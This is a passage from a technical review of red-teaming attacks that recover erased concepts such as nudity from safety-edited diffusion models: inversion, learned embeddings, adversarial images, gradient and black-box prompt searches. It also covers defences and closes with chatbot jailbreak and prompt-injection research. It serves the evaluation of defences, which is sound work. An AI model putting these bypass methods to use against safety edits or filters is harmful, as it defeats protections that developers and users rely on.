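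This is better evidence, but a random network is an easy case because it hasn't been trained on any pictures. The harder case is a model trained on pictures, but not on pictures of the concept in question. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, tested one for a different purpose. They used DDIM inversion to reconstruct pictures of other things with a diffusion model trained only on dog faces. The model reconstructed them about as accurately as it did dogs, with a mean absolute error of 0.073 for dogs, 0.073 for human faces, 0.074 for churches and 0.067 for galaxies.

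An energy test would probably not have caught this. Two random arrays of the size that Zhu and colleagues used are typically about 627 apart, and lower energy reduces that distance. The average distance was 607 for noise computed from dogs and 610 for noise computed from churches, so by this measure the church noise was slightly closer to ordinary noise than the dog noise was. Yet a simple classifier could tell the two kinds of noise apart 99% of the time.

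Zhu and colleagues also found that when they added randomness to the sampler, a human face reconstructed by the dog model gradually turned into a dog. The randomness destroys part of the stored picture, and the model has to fill in that part using its weights. A tester could do the same with an erased model to see whether the airplane survives, and compare the result with the unedited model's.

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) ran several other controls. They applied a more accurate inversion method to models edited by nine erasure methods and to the unedited model. A detector recognized churches in 96% of reconstructions from each of the seven erased models tested for that concept, and in 96% from the unedited one. The reconstructions were also almost equally accurate. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the erased models retain the concepts.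 But if inversion copies pictures, it would do so with the unedited model too, so this comparison can't show whether the erased models retained the concepts or inversion copied the pictures.

They also measured how likely the sampler would be to draw the computed noise, relative to noise computed from ordinary photographs without the concept. Successful erasure should make the concept's noise much less likely, but it made little difference. For churches, the erased models scored between 1.78 and 2.17, where higher means less likely, and the unedited model scored 2.06. The dog model again shows why such results are difficult to interpret, since noise for an unfamiliar subject can also resemble ordinary noise.

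Their last control comes closest to testing for copying. They cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them and inverted the result. The model's reconstruction error was roughly 13 times as large for the scrambled picture as for the intact church, and the scrambled picture's noise was less likely. Inversion therefore doesn't copy everything equally well. But scrambling a picture adds many sharp edges as well as changing its meaning, so the result shows that the model relies on knowledge of natural pictures but doesn't show that it relies on knowledge of churches.

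The inpainting probe raises the same question. In *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance* (2026), a model trained on images of bedrooms filled in missing parts of celebrity portraits slightly more accurately than an established method. Li and colleagues' attack, IVO, also needs this control. It starts from inverted noise and optimizes that noise until the erased model's predictions resemble the original model's.

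### Removing the picture from the noise

Weng and colleagues also propose a defence, IRECE, that disrupts the information stored in the noise. About a fifth of the way through generation, IRECE uses cross-attention to find the region of the latent associated with the erased class and replaces it with fresh random noise. The erased model then continues generating. With an empty prompt and noise computed on the erased model, IRECE lowered the reproduction rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.9% to 54.5% for UCE and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler.

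The drop suggests that the noise had supplied much of the object, but an unedited model with an empty prompt might also fill the region with something else. Running IRECE on the unedited model would show how much of the drop is due to erasure. The remaining successes don't prove that the edited model retains the concept, since the located region may not cover the whole object. As a defence, IRECE was tested only against attacks designed without it in mind, and an attacker who knew about it might store the picture differently.

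### How much the weights were worth

The learned embeddings better show how much access to the weights helps an attacker, because copying is less of a concern. An embedding for Stable Diffusion 1.4 has only 768 values and has to work with fresh starting noise, so it can't store the layout of a whole picture. Some concern remains because Textual Inversion can also make a generator produce objects it wasn't trained on. Learning embeddings on a model that was never trained on the class would show how much of the 56% to 91% came from this effect.

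Without the erased model's weights, perturbing the pictures recovered about two thirds of the lost success on ESD, a third on UCE and almost none on Receler. The weights were therefore hardest to replace on Receler, which was trained to resist attacks. On Receler, the attack with the weights succeeded in at least 40.9% of cases where the perturbed transfer attack failed. On ESD, that figure was at least 17.1%, and the transfer attack could have been the only one to succeed in at most 8.9% of cases.

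These figures describe one kind of attack without weights, in which the attacker prepared the input without looking at the erased model's pictures. A query attack that checked those pictures and kept the embeddings that worked might have closed more of the gap. But few attackers on a commercial model would have its unedited original as a surrogate, and a poorer surrogate could widen the gap.

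## A model trained to resist adversarial prompts, attacked through images

AdvUnlearn, like Receler, is an erasure method that trains against attacks, but it does so more systematically. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. Researchers have since attacked AdvUnlearn with words, learned embeddings and input images, so it is a good case for examining which kinds of attack this training protects against.

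### An attack inside the training loop

AdvUnlearn nests one optimization inside another. Let c be a prompt that names the erased concept, ε the noise prediction of the model being trained, and ε₀ the prediction of the original model. The inner problem is an attack:

c* = the prompt c′ near c that minimizes ‖ε(z, c′, t) − ε₀(z, c, t)‖²

It looks for a prompt that makes the new model predict what the original model predicted for the concept. The outer problem changes the weights so that this prompt stops working:

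minimize ‖ε(z, c*, t) − ε̄‖² + γ · average of ‖ε(z, r, t) − ε₀(z, r, t)‖²

with ε̄ = ε₀(z, ∅, t) − η · [ε₀(z, c, t) − ε₀(z, ∅, t)]

The target ε̄ comes from ESD and points away from the concept. The second term keeps the predictions for unrelated prompts r close to the original ones. In each of 1,000 rounds, the attack takes 30 gradient steps on the embedding of a token placed in front of the prompt, and then training updates the weights to resist the resulting embedding.

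Zhang and colleagues tried this on the denoiser and on the text encoder. They attacked each model with UnlearnDiffAtk, the white-box attack on words, and measured image quality with FID, which compares generated pictures with real ones (lower is better). The original model's FID was 16.70.

| Model with nudity erased | UnlearnDiffAtk success | FID |
|---|---|---|
| ESD, denoiser | 73.24% | 18.18 |
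| ESD, text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn, denoiser | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| AdvUnlearn, text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

AdvUnlearn lowered the attack's success by only about 8 points when applied to the denoiser. Even plain ESD resisted the attack when applied to the text encoder, but it ruined the pictures. Much of AdvUnlearn's robustness therefore seems to come from editing the text encoder, while the loss term for unrelated prompts keeps the model usable. Zhang and colleagues chose the text encoder for their main version, which leaves the denoiser unchanged from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

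This version also resisted UnlearnDiffAtk on other concepts, with the attack succeeding in 14% of cases for parachutes, 6% for churches and 2% for Van Gogh's style. Embeddings learned by Textual Inversion succeeded much more often, in 39.44% of cases for nudity, 48% for parachutes, 36% for churches and 28% for Van Gogh. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the larger space that embeddings offer, but the attack used in training also adjusts an embedding, so the size of the space can't be the whole explanation. The training attack has only 30 steps per round, while Textual Inversion learns from several pictures of the concept.

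### RACE, S-GRACE and AEGIS

*R.A.C.E* (Kim, Min and Yang, 2024) trains the denoiser instead. The method, RACE, adds a small change δ, with each value limited to ±0.1, to the concept's text embedding and trains the model to erase the concept for the changed embedding too. To save computation, it searches for δ at a single denoising step. Compared with ESD, RACE lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success on nudity from 80% to 47%, but FID rose from 18.88 to 25.16. For prompts about illegal acts, success fell only from 85% to 80%.

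In *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue that the adversarial examples in such training represent the concept poorly. They ran 200 prompts about nudity through the text encoder and measured the distance between the centre of those prompts and the centre of each method's adversarial examples. The distance was 188 for RACE and 108 for AdvUnlearn.

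Yin and colleagues' own method, S-GRACE, starts its search from related phrases written by a language model and penalizes examples that drift away from the concept. This reduced the distance to 23 with 32 examples, compared with 1,000 for AdvUnlearn. They claim at least 26% better erasure and 90% less training time. Against S-GRACE, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 12.68% of nudity prompts, compared with 21.13% against AdvUnlearn. But it succeeded on 73.47% of prompts about illegal acts.

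*AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also searches for a better representation of the concept, but uses it to set the target that the erased model learns to imitate. To protect other concepts, AEGIS penalizes changes to the weights, and applies the penalty only when it conflicts with the erasure. This removes the need for a set of unrelated prompts. Li and colleagues claim better robustness with less damage to the model, and report that UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds 8.45% of the time on nudity.

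They compare this with 64.79% for AdvUnlearn, the rate for its weaker version, which trains the denoiser. They chose that version because AEGIS also trains the denoiser. Against AdvUnlearn's main version, which trains the text encoder, AEGIS's lead would be about 13 points, not 56. The FID printed beside the 64.79% is 19.34, which Zhang and colleagues reported for the text-encoder version. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different text encoder, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against AEGIS rose to 26.76%.

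Yin et al. and Li et al. both tested their defences with UnlearnDiffAtk, Ring-A-Bell and P4D (another white-box search over words). All three attacks change only the prompt.

### An image prepared on a surrogate

Users can also give Stable Diffusion a starting picture. *REFORGE* (Zou, Li and colleagues, March 2026) attacks erased models through this input and leaves the prompt unchanged. It simplifies a picture of the erased concept to rough patches of colour, then adjusts the result by gradient descent so that a surrogate model's image encoder represents it more like the original. The attack concentrates the changes where the surrogate's cross-attention links the picture to the prompt.

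Zou and colleagues call REFORGE black-box because it doesn't need the erased model's weights. But it does use gradients from a surrogate model, which appears to be Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model the erased ones were made from. The erasure methods they tested don't edit the image encoder, so the gradients probably came from an exact copy of the target's encoder, as happens with CLIP in Ring-A-Bell.

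Each attack could ask the erased model for at most ten pictures. REFORGE's rivals were plain prompts, Ring-A-Bell and two other text attacks, SneakyPrompt and MMA. These are some of the success rates:

| Erasure method | Nudity: plain prompt | Nudity: Ring-A-Bell | Nudity: REFORGE | Parachute: plain prompt | Parachute: Ring-A-Bell | Parachute: REFORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 32.00% | 78.66% | 65.33% | 15.55% | 26.66% | 93.33% |
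| UCE | 54.66% | 65.33% | 69.33% | 6.66% | 20.00% | 71.11% |
| AdvUnlearn | 4.66% | 2.33% | 62.66% | 4.44% | 2.22% | 57.77% |
| DoCo | 76.00% | 93.33% | 89.33% | 46.66% | 64.44% | 91.11% |
| MACE | 24.00% | 11.33% | 14.66% | 6.66% | 17.77% | 11.11% |
| ConceptPrune | 94.66% | 100.00% | 98.00% | 95.55% | 100.00% | 97.77% |

On AdvUnlearn's nudity task, SneakyPrompt and MMA each succeeded in 1.33% of cases, and the success rates for all four kinds of text input ranged from 1.33% to 4.66%. Together, the four could have succeeded in at most 9.65% of cases, so the image attack worked and every text input failed in at least 53% of cases. The same calculation for parachutes gives at least 44%.

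For Van Gogh's style, the image attack hardly helped. It succeeded on 10 of 48 prompts against AdvUnlearn, and the plain prompts on 7.

### Where text inputs did better

On ESD's nudity task, Ring-A-Bell succeeded on 118 of 150 prompts (78.66%) and REFORGE on 98 (65.33%). Ring-A-Bell therefore succeeded on at least 20 prompts where REFORGE failed, probably because of the embedding that guides its search for words. It builds this embedding by averaging the differences between the embeddings of prompts with and without the concept, then adding the result to the embedding of a new prompt.

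ESD doesn't change the text encoder, so words that encode the concept in the attacker's copy of CLIP also encode it in the target. AdvUnlearn changes the text encoder, which makes Ring-A-Bell a transfer attack with a mismatched surrogate. That would explain why Ring-A-Bell's success rate falls to 2.33%.

Ring-A-Bell's images also matched the original prompts less well than REFORGE's. On ESD, the average CLIP score was 18.86 for Ring-A-Bell and 25.83 for REFORGE. Ring-A-Bell often brought nudity back but lost the rest of the scene, which a success rate based only on nudity doesn't measure.

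On MACE's nudity task, the plain prompt succeeded 36 times and REFORGE 22 times. REFORGE uses the same prompt and adds an image, so for at least 14 prompts the image prevented a failure that the prompt alone caused. A tester who ran only the image attack would have missed these failures, which the plain prompt reveals without any attack.

### Images with white-box access

Zou and colleagues did not run a white-box attack, so their results can't show whether a tester with the weights would have found the same failures. Liu, Zhang and colleagues had already attacked the image input with full access in *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back* (2025). Their attack, RECALL, mixes a reference picture of the concept with random noise and encodes the mixture as a latent. It then uses gradients from the erased model to adjust the latent until the model's noise predictions for it resemble those for the reference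 picture. Like REFORGE, RECALL leaves the prompt unchanged.

Liu and colleagues tested ten erasure methods. Their success rates against AdvUnlearn were:

| Input | Nudity | Church | Parachute | Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1.41% | 0% | 4% | 24% |
| Words found by UnlearnDiffAtk | 8.45% | 4% | 14% | 84% |
| Learned embedding | 37.32% | 58% | 48% | 86% |
| Unaltered reference picture alone | 4.23% | 8% | 88% | 0% |
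| Unaltered reference picture with prompt | 7.04% | 4% | 52% | 10% |
| RECALL | 60.56% | 62% | 94% | 92% |

UnlearnDiffAtk and RECALL both used the model's weights and followed gradients, yet RECALL succeeded about seven times as often on nudity. If both ran on the same prompts, RECALL succeeded where UnlearnDiffAtk failed in at least 52% of cases. The large gap in the REFORGE experiment therefore doesn't show that gradient attacks miss these failures. A gradient attack also finds them when it searches over the image, which UnlearnDiffAtk did not do.

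The learned embeddings also did far better than words without using an image, and for churches they came within 4 points of RECALL. So AdvUnlearn had left an opening on the text side as well. Only someone who can insert an embedding directly can use that opening, whereas an ordinary user can supply an image to a service that accepts pictures.

The unaltered pictures are an important control, since an input image may itself supply the concept. The reference picture alone succeeded in 88% of parachute cases, so RECALL's 94% is weak evidence about what the model retained. RECALL's 60.56% for nudity is stronger evidence, because the picture alone succeeded in only 4.23% of cases. Some of that gain may come from repeated attempts, because RECALL can continue for up to 50 denoising steps and stops as soon as the concept appears.

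REFORGE had no such control, and its search moves the rough picture towards a picture of the concept. Its 57.77% for parachutes is close to the 52% that Liu and colleagues got by submitting an unaltered picture with the prompt. The two experiments used different prompts and pictures, but the similar results suggest that REFORGE's optimization may have added little for this concept.

### The same defence with different scores

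UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against AdvUnlearn on the nudity task is 21.13% in the paper that introduced the defence but 8.45% in the RECALL paper. Both teams took prompts from the same public benchmark, and the rates are consistent with a set of 142 prompts, with 30 successes in the first paper and 12 in the second. The difference probably comes from the attack settings, the random seeds or the detector.

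For Van Gogh's style, the rates are 2% and 84%. The RECALL paper also reports a higher rate for ESD, 96% rather than 36%, so it probably used a looser test of whether a picture shows the style. Its parachute rates for UnlearnDiffAtk and learned embeddings, 14% and 48%, are identical to those of Zhang and colleagues, which suggests that both teams tested the same version of AdvUnlearn.

The success rate of plain prompts also varies between papers. They brought nudity back in ESD in 10.56% of cases in the RECALL paper, 14% in the RACE paper, 20.42% in the AEGIS paper and 32% in the REFORGE paper. Zou and colleagues took their prompts from a different collection and kept only those from which another generator had produced a picture of the concept, so their prompts may have been more explicit.

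RECALL's 60.56% and REFORGE's 62.66% on AdvUnlearn's nudity task are close, but for these reasons they don't show that access to the weights is useless to someone attacking through images. Running both attacks on the same prompts and images would settle the question. The contrast between text and image attacks is more reliable because it appears within each paper.

### What the training covers

Adversarial training lowers the loss on inputs that its inner attack can find. For AdvUnlearn, these are prompts with an altered token in front. Every real word has an embedding, so training on altered embeddings also gives some protection against unusual words. The loss does not involve images supplied by users. Similarly, the image classifiers trained on single-step attacks resisted those attacks but not multi-step ones.

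AdvUnlearn is also vulnerable because it trains the text encoder and leaves the image encoder and denoiser unchanged. A user's picture reaches the denoiser through the image encoder, so the trained text encoder can still influence the result through the prompt but can't remove anything from the picture. More rounds of training against prompts would not change this, nor would adversarial prompts that represent the concept more accurately. S-GRACE also trains only the text encoder, so it should have the same weakness.

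RACE and AEGIS change the denoiser, which processes the picture, so they could resist image attacks better. But their training also searches for attacks only in text, and the denoiser may behave as it did before that training when part of the concept is already in the latent. STEREO, which resisted adversarial prompts, had this problem in the completion test.

A developer could add image attacks to the inner problem, but this would slow training. AdvUnlearn already took 78.57 seconds per round with its 30-step attack. A one-step version took 12.13 seconds, but UnlearnDiffAtk then succeeded in 28.87% of cases instead of 21.13%. The developer would also have to decide what the model should do with a picture that already shows the erased concept, because users normally expect an image editor to preserve what is in their pictures.

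## Searching over words in image and language models

Many image services accept only a written prompt, and prompts are hard to search with gradients. The denoiser responds smoothly to small changes in an embedding, but a prompt consists of tokens from a fixed list, and almost no point between two tokens' embeddings corresponds to a token.

### Why the nearest token can be the wrong one

The obvious way to use gradients is to optimize an embedding freely, then replace it with the embedding of the nearest real token. This last step is called projection. To see how it can fail, suppose that an embedding has only two values, x and y, and that the attack tries to minimize the error

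L(x, y) = 10(x − 1)² + 0.1(y − 1)²

The error is zero at (1, 1), but no token lies there. Suppose also that the erased concept returns whenever the error is below 1. The attacker starts from one token and can replace it with either of two others, A and B:

| Token | Position | Distance from (1, 1) | Error predicted from the gradient | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting token | (0, 0) | 1.41 | – | 10.1 |
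| A | (1.5, 1) | 0.5 | −20.1 | 2.5 |
| B | (1, 3) | 2 | −10.5 | 0.4 |

Projection picks A because it is four times closer to the optimum than B, but the attack fails with A and would have succeeded with B. The error rises much faster along x than along y, and distance doesn't reflect this.

The attacker could instead skip the free optimization and use the gradient at the starting token to predict the error of each replacement:

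L(new) ≈ L(current) + ∇L(current) · (new − current)

The gradient at (0, 0) is (−20, −0.2), which gives the predictions in the table. Both are impossible because this error can't be negative. They also rank A ahead of B. A gradient describes the error close to the current token, but replacing a word moves far from it. In a real prompt, the best replacement at one position also depends on the words at the others.

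In this example, an attacker could try both tokens and measure the error, but real vocabularies are too large to try every token. CLIP has about 49,000 tokens, so a 16-token prompt allows nearly 800,000 single-token replacements. In practice, an attacker has to choose a few of them to try.

Attackers with more access can avoid searching over words. *VisualErase* (2026) describes how attacks on models with erased concepts have moved from word searches to learned embeddings, and then to methods that use no text. The latter two kinds of attack don't show what someone could achieve by typing a prompt.

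### P4D, which projects at every step

Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting4Debugging*, introduced P4D, a white-box attack that projects throughout the search instead of only at the end. It starts with a picture of the unwanted concept, which the unprotected model generated from an ordinary prompt. After adding noise to the picture's latent to get zₜ, it minimizes

‖ε₀(zₜ, c, t) − ε(zₜ, F(v), t)‖²

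Here ε₀ is the unprotected model's noise prediction with the original prompt's embedding c, and ε is the protected model's prediction. The attack can adjust the token embeddings v freely, and F replaces each of them with the nearest real token. If L is the error above, each step is

v ← v − γ · ∇L(F(v))

where γ sets the size of the step. P4D therefore measures the error and its gradient for a real prompt, but applies the change to v. Small changes accumulate in v until one of the tokens switches to another. In the two-value example, a search that projects only at the end stops at A, whereas P4D would measure A's error and keep moving.

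Chin and colleagues ran 3,000 steps per prompt. They generated a picture every 50 steps and kept the prompt whose picture looked most like the original. One version, P4D-N, writes 16 tokens from scratch. The other, P4D-K, keeps the original prompt and inserts a new token after every three of its tokens.

They tested only prompts that produced unsafe pictures with the unprotected model and safe ones with the protected model. For ESD with nudity erased, this left 361 prompts. They generated three pictures from each altered prompt and counted a success if a classifier flagged any of them:

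| Change to the prompt | Success against ESD |
|---|---|
| 16 random tokens | 0.95% |
| Random tokens inserted into the original | 14.13% |
| Original words shuffled | 11.36% |
| 16 free embeddings, no projection | 13.32% |
| Free embeddings inserted, no projection | 27.68% |
| P4D-N | 50.65% |
| P4D-K | 47.19% |
| Either version of P4D | 66.58% |

The results without projection are surprising because a free search can use the embedding of every real token as well as everything in between, so a perfect free search could not do worse than one restricted to real tokens. The optimization must have gone wrong. Perhaps the free embeddings matched the noise predictions for one picture but didn't work as prompts when the model started from pure noise. Restricting the search to real tokens may have kept it among inputs that the model handles normally.

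This doesn't mean that projection generally helps. When the erased concept was cars, free embeddings inserted into the prompt succeeded in 41.54% of cases, slightly more than either version of P4D. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, freely learned embeddings usually did far better than words found by UnlearnDiffAtk, but each embedding was learned from 100 pictures.

The signal guiding the search also affected the results. P4D takes its update rule from an earlier method called PEZ. When PEZ used only CLIP to match a prompt to a reference picture, it succeeded against ESD in 12.47% of cases. When it minimized the erased model's error in predicting the added noise, as UnlearnDiffAtk does, it succeeded in 26.59%. P4D-N compares the erased model's prediction with the original model's, and it succeeded in 50.65%. All three searches project onto real tokens, so projection can't explain the differences.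 But against the other three protected models, P4D-N's success rate was either less than 5 percentage points above that of the best competing method or slightly below it.

### White-box searches that miss each other's finds

Chin and colleagues report how often at least one version of P4D succeeded, a figure we usually lack, so we can calculate exactly how often only one version did. Against ESD, both versions succeeded on 31.3% of the prompts, only P4D-N on 19.4%, and only P4D-K on 15.9%. Both are gradient attacks with the same access that minimize the same error, yet each missed many failures that the other found.

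Changing the number of tokens had a similar effect. P4D-N succeeded on 54.85% of prompts with 8 tokens, 50.65% with 16 and 59.00% with 32, but on 77.91% with at least one of the three lengths. On 27% of prompts, a tester who used only the default of 16 would therefore have missed a failure that the same algorithm found with 8 or 32. Some of this difference is probably due to chance, since P4D-N starts from random tokens and a second run with 16 would also have found new failures.

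Comparing BEAP with UnlearnDiffAtk is the right way to assess claims about black-box search. Against ESD, BEAP succeeded on 95% of its prompts and UnlearnDiffAtk on 61%. Further white-box runs with other settings might have closed much of this 34-point gap.

Some defences also hinder the search in a way that resembles gradient masking. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) leaves the model's weights unchanged and steers every denoising step away from a list of unwanted concepts. Chin and colleagues turned this steering off while P4D-N searched for prompts, then turned it back on to test them. Success rose from 25.67% to 40.98% against one setting of SLD and from 34.03% to 50.25% against another. They compare the effect to obfuscated gradients. As with the PGD attack that skipped the denoising front end, the search leaves out the defence, but the final test includes it.

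A more thorough fix is to measure the actual error of candidate tokens instead of relying on the gradient's ranking. Coordinate descent does this one position at a time. It keeps the other tokens fixed, tries a number of replacements, keeps the best, and moves on to another position. An attacker with the weights can use the gradient to shortlist tokens, then measure the error for each. In the two-value example, any shortlist that contained B would lead to the right choice.

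RECORD is a white-box attack that uses coordinate descent to find prompts that make erased image generators produce the erased content again. It is the most direct evidence against the claim that searching over words requires a black-box method, because it keeps the access of earlier white-box attacks and replaces their weakest part, the search method. Komaei Koma and colleagues compared BEAP with only one white-box attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, so their result can't show that other white-box attacks would miss BEAP's unique finds. Running coordinate descent on the same 200 prompts would show how many of those finds remain unique to BEAP.

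Coordinate descent can get stuck when two words have to change together and neither change helps alone. It also can't correct a misleading signal, and the noise-prediction error is sometimes misleading.

### DiffZOO, which estimates gradients from pictures

DiffZOO, by Dang and colleagues, by contrast has no access to any part of the target, not even the text encoder, and tries to estimate from queries the gradient that a white-box attacker would compute. For each token in the prompt, the language model BERT proposes 20 substitutes. DiffZOO assigns each token a probability of replacement and each substitute a weight. It samples prompts from these probabilities, has the target generate pictures, and scores them with a detector.

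Because the probabilities are continuous, DiffZOO can adjust each probability z with the usual zeroth-order estimate, comparing the scores at z + δ and z − δ. But δ is typically around 0.00001, and such a small change in a probability almost never changes which words DiffZOO draws. If it uses the same random numbers at both values, the two prompts will nearly always be identical, and so will their scores if the starting noise is also the same. If it makes separate draws, the scores will differ mostly by chance, and dividing that difference by 2δ produces an enormous slope estimate. Either way, the estimate carries very little information. A larger δ would work better, as it did in the one-dimensional classifier example.

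The experiment includes a useful control, DiffZOO-Lite, which replaces words with BERT's substitutes at random and tests the same number of candidate prompts. These are the average success rates against six protected versions of Stable Diffusion, with 100 prompts for each concept:

| Attack | Nudity | Violence | Average time, nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 21% | 6% | – |
| Ring-A-Bell | 49% | 23% | 24.2 hours |
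| Random substitutes | 50% | 80% | 2.2 hours |
| DiffZOO | 58% | 93% | 40.3 hours |

The printed nudity average for Ring-A-Bell is 42.67%, but its six individual rates average 48.67%. Dang and colleagues claim a gain of 8.5 points over earlier work, but that figure is DiffZOO's lead on nudity over their own random baseline.

Random substitution accounts for 77% of DiffZOO's improvement over the original prompts for nudity and 85% for violence. The remaining gain required many more pictures. With Dang and colleagues' settings, one gradient estimate takes 384 pictures even if DiffZOO varies all the probabilities at once, so five steps would take 1,920, in addition to at most 48 for testing candidate prompts. With that many pictures, random substitution could have tested about 40 times as many prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that estimating gradients was worthwhile.

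It does show how much a very simple black-box search can find. But Dang and colleagues ran no white-box attack that used the denoiser, and comparing their rates with other papers' doesn't fill the gap, as the results for ESD with nudity erased show:

| Attack | Needs the target's weights? | What it changes | Success of original prompts | Success of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4D-N | Yes | All 16 tokens of a new prompt | 0%, by selection | 51% |
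| DiffZOO | No | Some words, using substitutes | 9% | 52% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Yes | A few added tokens | 46% | 61% |
| BEAP | No | The whole prompt | 46% | 95% |

Only the last two rows come from the same experiment. P4D-N and DiffZOO have almost the same success rate, but P4D-N was tested only on prompts that ESD had already handled safely, which is a harder test.

### Readable prompts and gibberish

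BEAP avoids the problem of choosing tokens by having a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, write whole prompts that describe the concept without naming it. Komaei Koma and colleagues also tested the attack without its list of related words from a text encoder, a change that makes it black-box by any definition. This version succeeded in 94.6% of cases on average across the five erased models, compared with 97.8% for the full version, so the attack works nearly as well without the list that puts its black-box label in dispute.

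A smaller test with golf balls gives the clearest sign that BEAP does more than exploit weak erasure. On a model edited with Receler, none of 50 ordinary prompts mentioning golf balls produced one. Ring-A-Bell brought them back in 8% of cases, and BEAP in 92%, after an average of five rounds of ten prompts. The test included no white-box attack.

Komaei Koma and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, which required the picture to contain the concept, match the original request and look good. By this standard, BEAP's average fell to 53.2%, UnlearnDiffAtk's to 18.8% and Ring-A-Bell's to zero. The comparison favours BEAP because its search used the same two scores for match and quality, while UnlearnDiffAtk's search used neither.

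Researchers often object that attacks on prompts produce gibberish, which a simple filter could catch. Komaei Koma and colleagues measured this with a gibberish detector and with perplexity, which is higher the less probable a text is according to a language model:

| Prompts | Flagged as gibberish | Mean perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark prompts | 51% | 505 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 100% | 4,736 |
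| BEAP without the word list | 33% | 653 |
| BEAP | 26% | 569 |

The detector caught all of Ring-A-Bell's prompts, but it also flagged half of the originals. A filter that rejected so many ordinary prompts would be unusable. A limit on perplexity looks more promising, since the average for Ring-A-Bell's prompts is about nine times that of the originals. The averages don't show how many ordinary prompts such a limit would block, because that depends on how widely their perplexities vary.

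These figures also don't show that gradients produce gibberish, because Ring-A-Bell uses a genetic algorithm and the comparison includes neither UnlearnDiffAtk nor P4D. A more likely cause of the gibberish is that Ring-A-Bell's search doesn't reward readable text. DiffZOO uses no gradients from the target either, and the examples Dang and colleagues print are often garbled, even though a language model suggested the substitutes. Gradient attacks can also preserve some meaning. P4D-K keeps the original prompt in place and did almost as well against ESD as P4D-N, which generates its tokens from scratch.

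Whether a prompt needs to be readable depends on the purpose of the test. A gibberish prompt can prove that a model still produces a concept that was supposed to be erased from it, and Chin and colleagues argue that developers should prevent harmful output however unlikely people are to type the prompt. But a filter can stop a gibberish prompt without any change to the model. A readable prompt is harder to filter, and an ordinary user might write it by accident.

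### Indirect descriptions written in advance

*Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) tested this kind of accident with EraseEval, an evaluation whose prompts suggest a concept without naming it. For example, a prompt for a painting of a starry night brought back Van Gogh's style in a model edited to remove it. GPT-4o wrote most of the prompts, and EraseEval kept those that produced the concept in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. Fuchi and Takagi wrote the prompts by hand for a few concepts, including Pikachu and the artist Greg Rutkowski.

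Unlike BEAP, EraseEval doesn't revise its prompts after seeing an erased model's pictures. It measures how well erasure withstands ordinary rephrasing rather than a persistent attacker. Fuchi and Takagi applied it to 11 erasure methods and 18 concepts, generating five pictures per prompt.

The score for prompts that name the concept, M₁, compares descriptions of the original model's picture and the erased model's. The score for indirect prompts, M₂, compares the pictures themselves:

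M₂ = λ · cos(I(original picture), I(erased model's picture))

The function I turns a picture into an embedding, and cos measures how similar two embeddings are. λ is 0 if two separate checks both find the erased concept, and 1 otherwise. A high score therefore means the concept is gone while the rest of the picture has survived.

For artistic styles, M₁ was between 0.93 and 0.98 for all 11 methods, but M₂ was only between 0.18 and 0.58. The method that scored 0.58 also badly damaged pictures of other things, and without it the highest M₂ was 0.42. Indirect prompts did less harm with copyrighted characters and logos (M₂ between 0.43 and 0.69) and with celebrities (between 0.48 and 0.75). Fuchi and Takagi suggest that copyrighted content is harder to evoke without naming it.

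M₂ can fall because the concept came back or because the rest of the picture changed, so it is not a success rate. For ESD, an M₂ of 0.178 on styles means the style returned in at most 82% of pictures, since the similarity can't exceed 1, but the true share could be much lower. M₁ and M₂ also measure different kinds of similarity, so some of the drop from one to the other may come from that difference.

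EraseEval included no gradient attack, so it can't show that white-box searches miss these failures. But its prompts show that finding these failures may not require the weights or any search against the erased model. AdvUnlearn would have been an interesting test, since its training covers altered prompts, but Fuchi and Takagi left it out because erasing one concept took more than five hours.

### The same problem in chatbots

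Chatbots also receive text as tokens, so gradient attacks on them face the same difficulty. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used brute force to find inputs that made a language model produce a chosen text, then checked whether the gradient attacks of the time could find such inputs too. The attacks often couldn't, so a failed attack was poor evidence that a model was safe.

Carlini and colleagues also used gradients to change the pixels of images given to chatbots, and these attacks worked easily. The contrast with text attacks suggests that the difficulty was in searching over words rather than in using gradients. Carlini and colleagues expected better text attacks to follow.

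Later that year, Andy Zou and colleagues published GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which made gradient attacks on chatbots far more effective. GCG uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for each token, measures the actual loss for a sample of them and keeps the best. Coordinate descent applies the same fix in attacks on image generators.

HarmBench, a 2024 paper that introduced a benchmark for comparing attacks on chatbots, also trained a model to resist GCG and tested it against other attacks. The model resisted GCG well, but attacks in which a second language model kept rewriting the request succeeded much more often. Those attacks need only the chatbot's replies, so in this case black-box search found failures that a strong gradient attack missed.

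The result is weaker evidence about gradients in general, because the training specifically targeted GCG. Similarly, in image generators, AdvUnlearn resisted UnlearnDiffAtk's word search better than RECALL's gradient search over images. A fair white-box test of the HarmBench model would need a gradient attack that its training did not cover.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tests defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to answer requests it should refuse, and against prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the model reads. It adapts its attacks to each defence, using gradients, reinforcement learning, search and human testers, and the stronger adaptive versions bypass the defences. The last three methods can work from the model's outputs alone, so their success shows that an attacker may not need the weights. A tester would have to adapt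 a gradient attack with equal care before concluding that it would have missed the same failures.

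## Failures that show only when the model's internals are examined

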